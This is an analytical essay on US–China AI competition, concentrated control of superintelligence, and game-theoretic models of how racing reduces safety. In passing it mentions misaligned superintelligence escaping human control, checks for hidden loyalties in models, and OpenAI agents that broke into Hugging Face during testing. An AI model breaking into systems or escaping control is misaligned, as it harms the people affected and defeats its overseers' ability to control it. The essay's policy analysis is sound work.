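The comparison is imperfect because a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, while a dictator would probably want living subjects and might have kinder heirs. But rulers have often had to treat people tolerably because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and a ruler with a superintelligence might need none of them.

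The commander could also be a private company. "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves," Amodei wrote in the January essay that Axios quotes, after discussing authoritarian governments. AI companies own large data centres, know best how to use their models and have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei notes that the East India Company took on some functions of a state, and worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold the company to its mission.

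Karpf (2026) is not satisfied with such arrangements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic is currently winning that race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wants people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

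Most of Amodei's remedies would divide control of AI systems. The Decoder reported that his main worry about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests giving the courts or a legal review panel an off switch for such weapons and banning their domestic use. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise recommend that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and that several independent groups have access to the most advanced capabilities.

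A more radical answer is to give the technology to everyone. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the most advanced AI for a tiny minority and everyone else gets weak versions. He wants the best systems to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make them so. Publishing weights prevents a monopoly, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. If a superintelligence's weights were published, dictators and terrorists would get them too. Dividing command of one system avoids this, but it depends on institutions that a determined faction cannot capture.

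Beating China and preventing concentrated power call for different sizes of American lead. A two-year lead might protect democracies from Beijing, but it might also leave no foreign power able to restrain an American president or chief executive who took personal control of the winning system. A close race would preserve that foreign check but leave less time for safety work.

### How much worse would Chinese command be, and for whom?

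If a rival commanded a controlled superintelligence, some people would have more to lose than others. If China had it, Americans could lose their vote and the protection of their courts, and the state that already represses Uyghurs and Chinese dissidents would grow stronger. A Chinese official would instead fear an American victory, and so might an ordinary Chinese citizen who expected it to bring foreign domination. Someone in Brazil or Nigeria has no vote in either country, and American courts protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans.

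Amodei tries to give other countries a stake in a democratic victory. He proposes a coalition whose members would share chips, economic benefits and defence while keeping authority over their own affairs. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. But Amodei also wants to make staying outside steadily less attractive, and members would work together to deny chips to adversaries. Under those conditions, a country might join because it had little choice.

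The best evidence that it matters a great deal whether the United States or China wins is how each government treats people who oppose it. American voters can still remove their leaders, and courts can overrule those leaders. The Chinese Communist Party permits no comparable opposition, and it already has much of the surveillance system that AI would strengthen. For most people in democracies, a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, as long as their own institutions survived the American victory.

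But superintelligence might not leave those institutions as they are. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He writes that Amodei "imagines a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution": Amodei warns that AI could escape human control and remake society, yet when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey familiar states in the existing international order.

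Invented numbers can illustrate how much accountability at home matters. Suppose an American values superintelligence at 100 under an accountable American government, 20 under an American dictator and 10 under the Chinese Communist Party. If accountability has a 90 percent chance of surviving an American victory, that victory has an expected value of 92, which is 82 more than a Chinese victory. The difference falls to 50 if the chance is 50 percent, and to 18 if it is 10 percent. Much of the reason to want one's own country to win therefore depends on its domestic safeguards.

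Even sincere supporters of such safeguards can find them hard to keep. The Decoder describes Amodei's central demand as a rule that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. It notes that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Neither arrangement is comparable to Xinjiang, but they show that governments and companies in democracies can have reasons to use AI for surveillance and force, so the rules for such uses matter more.

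### Does seeking dominance provoke the rival?

Anthropic expects a wide American lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Some advocates of an all-out effort would wait until American victory was certain, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules.

This plan runs into the Manhattan Trap, because China would have the most reason to attack before the offer came. Bauschard argues that a large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were nearing AGI. The promise not to interfere would also be hard to believe, since a country with total military superiority could break it without fear of punishment.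 China would be safer with an agreement it could still enforce.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests how such plans sound in China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry read the essay as evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei accepted the eventual need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". That status would also make the company a target in a serious crisis.

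Chinese officials' anger is weak evidence, because Beijing would object to limits on its chip supply whatever reason Americans gave. The two governments have also kept talking. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. American export controls evidently did not rule out a modest agreement of this kind, though a hotline requires far less of either side than a slowdown would.

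How strongly China reacts to a growing lead will probably depend on whether it fears losing sales or losing its nuclear deterrent.

### Why solving control makes ownership matter more

The owner's values matter only to the extent that control is likely. In the earlier break-even calculation, a country values its own controlled system at 100, a rival's at *v* and loss of control at 0. If *c* is the chance of control and *w* is the country's chance of winning, the expected value is *c* × (100*w* + *v*(1 − *w*)).

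Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is therefore worth 0.1 × *c* × (100 − *v*), which grows in proportion to the chance of control. Raising the chance of control by ten points is worth 0.1 × (100*w* + *v*(1 − *w*)), regardless of how likely control already is. The table compares the two when each side has a 50 percent chance of winning.

| Value of a rival's controlled system (*v*) | Ten more points of control | Ten more points of winning, if control is 10% likely | If control is 50% likely | If control is 90% likely |
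|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| −50 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

When control is only 10 percent likely, a country in any row gains more from improving that chance than from improving its chance of winning, even if it would rather lose control than see its rival win. When control is 90 percent likely, a country that values a rival's victory at zero or below gains more from improving its chance of winning, but one that values it at 40 should still care more about control. The same person could therefore put control first today and ownership first after a breakthrough in safety research, without changing their values. The table is based on the assumption that the two chances are independent, but racing to improve the chance of winning may lower the chance of control.

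The same arithmetic applies to political control. If *v* is the value of a system held by an unaccountable domestic faction, a breakthrough in technical control also makes it more important to keep that faction from power.

Whether people can control a superintelligence is the first question, but they have to deal with ownership and political control before it is answered. Governments are already deciding who may buy chips, and companies are deciding who can change a model's instructions and whose orders it should refuse. Once one group has an obedient superintelligence, it can use the system to resist any attempt to make the group share power. If courts are to have an off switch, somebody has to build it before then, because the system's commander would have little reason to add one later.

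## The case that there is no race to win

People who prioritize control over superintelligence and people who prioritize who builds it disagree about what the winner would get, but both assume that somebody can win. A third group accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, as countries compete over many industries, but denies that either can end the competition by finishing first.

### No finish line

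The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the United States to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that the space race had a clear end, a flag on the Moon, and AI has none. Each side will keep adding capabilities, and new weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or frightening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who plan to do this should admit it. If officials have no such plan, an American lead is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and it doesn't justify exempting AI from the weighing of costs and benefits that governments apply to drugs and power plants.

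The atomic bomb is an obvious counterexample, which Sam Roggeveen addresses in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Coming first mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany or Japan had built the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted four years, far longer than today's lead in AI, but the Soviet Union still caught up. Roggeveen quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese developers to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. The first to reach it would then have very little time to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

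### Leaky knowledge

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's advances speed up its followers. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Keeping methods secret doesn't fully prevent this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and disclosed little about its methods. But rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Followers also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models in such campaigns by three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

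If followers learn this way, racing ahead gains less time than it seems to, and a leader that slows down also slows its followers. But some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for making the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. The methods AI depends on spread easily, but the best chips are very hard to copy.

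### Inventing a technology and using it

Even a country that kept its inventions to itself might gain little from them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in past industrial revolutions, spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy helped a country more than inventing them first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, explain why this spread takes so long in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024,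 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but using it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to compete by neglecting safety, because a country that carelessly deploys faulty systems suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where a government is most likely to accept accidents in return for speed.

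China's official plans fit the idea that power comes from using AI widely. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about bringing AI into industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, are more ambitious than their government.

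A technology can leave latecomers badly off even if it has no finish line. The industrial revolution had none, but the order in which countries industrialised did much to decide which of them ruled others. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and India about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, China's share was 6 percent and India's was below 2 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

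That took over a century, so a lead of a few months would not have mattered. Such a lead would matter more if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think this is likely unless countries agree to slow down.

### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre, a defence analyst, used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which competition between rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Military spending has historically grown by an average of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in arms races it grows by more than 10 percent and can reach 25. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race.

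Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget requests have since grown quickly, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or around 31 percent a year. (This is evidently a narrower count than Bloomberg's.) But Wallace's test applies to total military spending, and $1.8 billion is still a tiny part of that.

AI still fails Wallace's definition, but only because the definition leaves out most of the money, including the budgets that pay for the most capable systems. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Scharre argued in 2021 that private spending made the term "arms race" even less apt, because little of it went into weapons. That distinction has weakened now that a commercial model like Kimi K3 can complete a simulated attack on a company network.

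Scharre still considers the competition dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe, and he worries that countries afraid of falling behind will skip tests. Militaries sometimes skip tests even without a race. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

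### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners. They warned about the rhetoric but did not measure its effects. In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He called the story a dangerous fiction because it could become self-fulfilling.

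Transformer's article draws on a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, who traced how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. According to a New Yorker report, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the result of such arguments.

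People who profit from a claim can still be right about it, so the lobbying does not show that the race is imaginary. China's published plans are better evidence, but they also make it harder to argue that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If nine years of American race talk had provoked a Chinese sprint, the plans should show it, and the critics themselves read them as showing no such sprint.

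The effect is easier to see in the United States, where fear of losing the race helped bring about the export controls of 2022 and the deregulation of 2025. Transformer's evidence about China is mainly an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the US AI Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. Rendall and colleagues think China may yet feel compelled to race if the race narrative becomes widely accepted.

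### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Two countries can race even if there is nothing to win, because in the assurance game a false belief that the other side will race can lead a country to race just as a true one would. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. They also quote Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI in a variety of systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who acts on that view creates the same dangers whether or not there is anything to win.

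The critics' argument could still change what officials do. If a government came to believe that a narrow lead brings no lasting advantage, its situation would be closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

### When AI does the research

A harder objection is that AI could turn a small lead into a large one by automating AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and AI makes research ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level of capability. The leader would then make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the follower reached that level.

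The follower then speeds up too and makes the same progress in three months, so the lead is still three months. But the gap in capability is now much larger, and 30 months' worth of progress might be enough to overpower a rival when three months' worth was not. The lead also grows if the follower speeds up less, for instance because it has fewer chips. At Parrack's ratio of 1.9 between American and Chinese research speeds, the follower would need nearly six months instead of three. If it could steal the leader's model, it would need almost no time.

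Arbel and Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would give anyone a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and that progress would eventually depend on hardware, industry and electricity, where China has strengths. Narayanan is more guarded. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, because people who expect a decisive winner usually expect such a discontinuity.

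Narayanan does not think the exception applies yet. In a note on Anthropic's chart tracking the automation of its own work, he points out that the highest level of automation is still at 0 percent. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. He agrees that this could change if AI improved itself without people, and he considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

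### The arguments in late 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Mathematics has become one of them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, followed in November. The mathematician Lin Lin writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* (2026) that the machines that produced this work now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived.

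This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's two specific predictions, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expected faster progress in fields where mistakes do little harm, such as mathematics. AI research may be more like mathematics than medicine in this respect, since much of it is running experiments on computers. If so, it could speed up long before the rest of the economy does.

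The argument about slow adoption has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson observes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 percent. Slow adoption does not prevent early disasters, though. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the risks would come mainly from deploying AI, and that a system would have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

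Knowledge has kept leaking, at least through the models that companies release. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation. The companies may have been less close than the timing suggests, because one could have published in response to the other. The American lead over China has also narrowed to about three months while AI has taken on more of the work of building AI.

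Whether anyone can win depends on what happens to leads of a few months as AI does more of the research. If these leads keep shrinking, the critics are probably right that nobody can stay ahead for long. If they grow, or if a few months' lead comes to mean a much larger gap in capability, the first developer could gain a lasting advantage. Outsiders may not be able to detect this change from public models, because a company could keep its best systems private, which would also prevent rivals from distilling them.

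## How competition reduces safety in formal models

Companies and governments may neglect safety if they believe that coming first matters, even if it would bring no lasting advantage. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this behavior. The earlier payoff tables gave each country only two choices, to race or to hold back. In most of the models below, competitors choose how much safety to give up, so the danger can vary with the number of competitors, their hostility and what they know about each other.

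### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

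A careless team can therefore beat a more capable one. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely makes up for a lack of skill if µ is 10 but always does if µ is 0.1.

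Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find it, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

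1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The number of teams makes no difference here, because a larger field has more rivals to overtake but each is less likely to be the one in front.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so turning a defeat into a victory gains it *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

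At the equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n* and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won.

If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

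If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake by setting its own just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. When enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader takes only 30 percent of full precautions and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

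The table shows the overall risk of disaster that these formulas give for four cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In the first row, two teams without information choose a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between the teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. The gap averages 0.5, and the maximum brings the leader's average safety slightly below that.

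In the model, when teams have no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25 to 70 percent, and halving the enmity between two teams eliminates it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

They were surprised that information increases the danger. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities can't tell whether they are weak enough to need a gamble or close enough to a rival for a gamble to work. Private information is dangerous mainly when every team is weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins. Public information is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close. Both situations become rarer as µ grows, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, which is why the last two figures in the bottom row are so far apart. But secrecy is not always the better policy, because public information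 is slightly safer than private information when enmity is 0.5.

### When luck also matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is *d* higher than the other's, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss, and when *m* is infinite, the model is the same as the 2013 one. When *m* is 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives a 95 percent chance.

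More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6. In a less decisive race, even closely matched states have little to gain by giving up safety, so knowing the size of the gap helps.

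They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. But Soviet leaders offered no proof, and the US Air Force, which believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, had reason to hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was ahead, but its lead was narrow, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory, but one case for each prediction is weak evidence.

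Chinese models are about three months behind American ones on public tests, so both sides can see that the race is close. In this respect, the AI race resembles the space race after Sputnik more than the missile race. The model implies that a race both sides know is close is dangerous if a small lead decides the outcome. If the critics who deny that anyone can win are right, the same test results could calm both sides.

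The loser of a race can also cause a disaster. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and their developer did not have to win a race first. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its capability, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, then each state takes only half the precautions it would take if only the winner could cause harm. Some of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival, so each relies on the other to be careful.

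Being behind does not always make a state reckless. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, if a state that is behind is not very capable, or if its rivals are only moderately hostile, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

The 2013 model sets no limit on a team's resources, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a fixed budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for reducing the chance of a catastrophe. When an industry's total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

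There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of AGI for each firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm values winning safely at 100, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a catastrophe at −200. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, winning has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. If extra competitors raise the chance to 40 percent, the value falls to −20, and the firm would rather that nobody built AGI. But a rival's victory at the same risk would be worth −80, so if somebody is going to build it, the firm still wants to be first.

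This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds every firm would let each one escape a race it dislikes but cannot quit on its own. The executives' behaviour does not prove that they think this way, since a company might also want regulation to burden smaller competitors.

Larger budgets per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. A plausible explanation is that a firm with few rivals expects to benefit from AGI, so an earlier arrival improves its prospects and gives it more to protect, and it can afford to spend much of the extra money on safety. A firm with many rivals expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Its rivals' larger budgets bring that harm closer,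 which gives it more reason to try to build AGI first.

Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers by taking resources away from safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or fund a public project that puts safety first. However, merging American companies would not remove their Chinese rivals, and it would leave fewer people in control of the most powerful systems.

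### The value of a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster labs move when they compete than when they follow a common rule. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

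In Gan's model, the hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, rises with the AI's capability and how fast it improves, and falls as labs learn more about safety. Slowing down gives labs more time to learn before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the dangers of that level for more months. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period and calls the net reduction in this total from one more month of delay "the value of a month". When the total is small, reducing it by 0.01 lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

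A lab will accept another month of delay only if the value of that month is high enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. Two forces make labs demand a higher value than the industry would as a whole:

- **The contest for the prize.** A lab that delays alone is less likely to become the commercial leader. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If all the labs delay together, none of them loses its place.
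- **The unshared hazard.** A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the business of all three, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later and 2.5 percent because of the contest with other labs. The lab counts only a third of the damage its speed does to the industry, so it will accept the delay only if the hazard falls by at least three times that percentage, or about 8.3 percent. Under a rule shared by all the labs that maximises their joint payoff, a 0.25 percent reduction in the hazard is enough to justify the delay.

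In general, the racing threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds. The common rule's threshold is *r*. The table shows how these thresholds affect the pace of development.

| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
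|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between three racing labs and a common rule. But if labs first have to account for all the hazard their own research adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The effects of the contest and the ignored harm multiply, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to anything it can gain from speed. It would therefore be misleading to attribute nine-tenths of the danger to the contest.

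One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convince them that it will. In Gan's model, when one of several equally matched labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with the value that every lab keeps, but speed up if it is small.

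If all the labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would also slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed is less effective. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise capability research to the other 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, that chance falls to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

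### How far to trust the numbers

The figures for three racing labs are inputs to Gan's model. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the contest sensitivity so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative rather than estimates. The model can only calculate what would happen under other rules if that scenario were right.

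The results change considerably with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65. If the original contest is half as sensitive to speed, racing labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity would make labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes.

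The 69-month takeoff also depends on the questionable assumption that labs' total computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it almost 3,000 times. That growth is why labs can reach top-level AI with 0.06 percent of their computing power. An industry that had nearly stopped improving its models might not keep buying chips at that rate. The 12-month delay is easier to imagine, and it lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

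### When competition makes firms wait

Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI product at once or test it first and release it later. Testing may miss a fault, but release reveals for certain whether the product is safe. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its product proves safe and its rival enters later.

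An example with invented numbers shows how much this advantage matters. Each product has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe. There are two periods. In each, a firm earns 1 if it serves the whole market with a safe product and loses 10 if it releases an unsafe product to the whole market. Two firms that release at the same time share the market and any losses equally. Tests find every fault. The table gives a firm's expected payoff.

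| What the two firms do | First mover keeps 70% of the market | First mover keeps 60% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| The firm releases at once, its rival tests | 0.557 | 0.476 |
| The firm tests, its rival releases at once | 0.333 | 0.414 |
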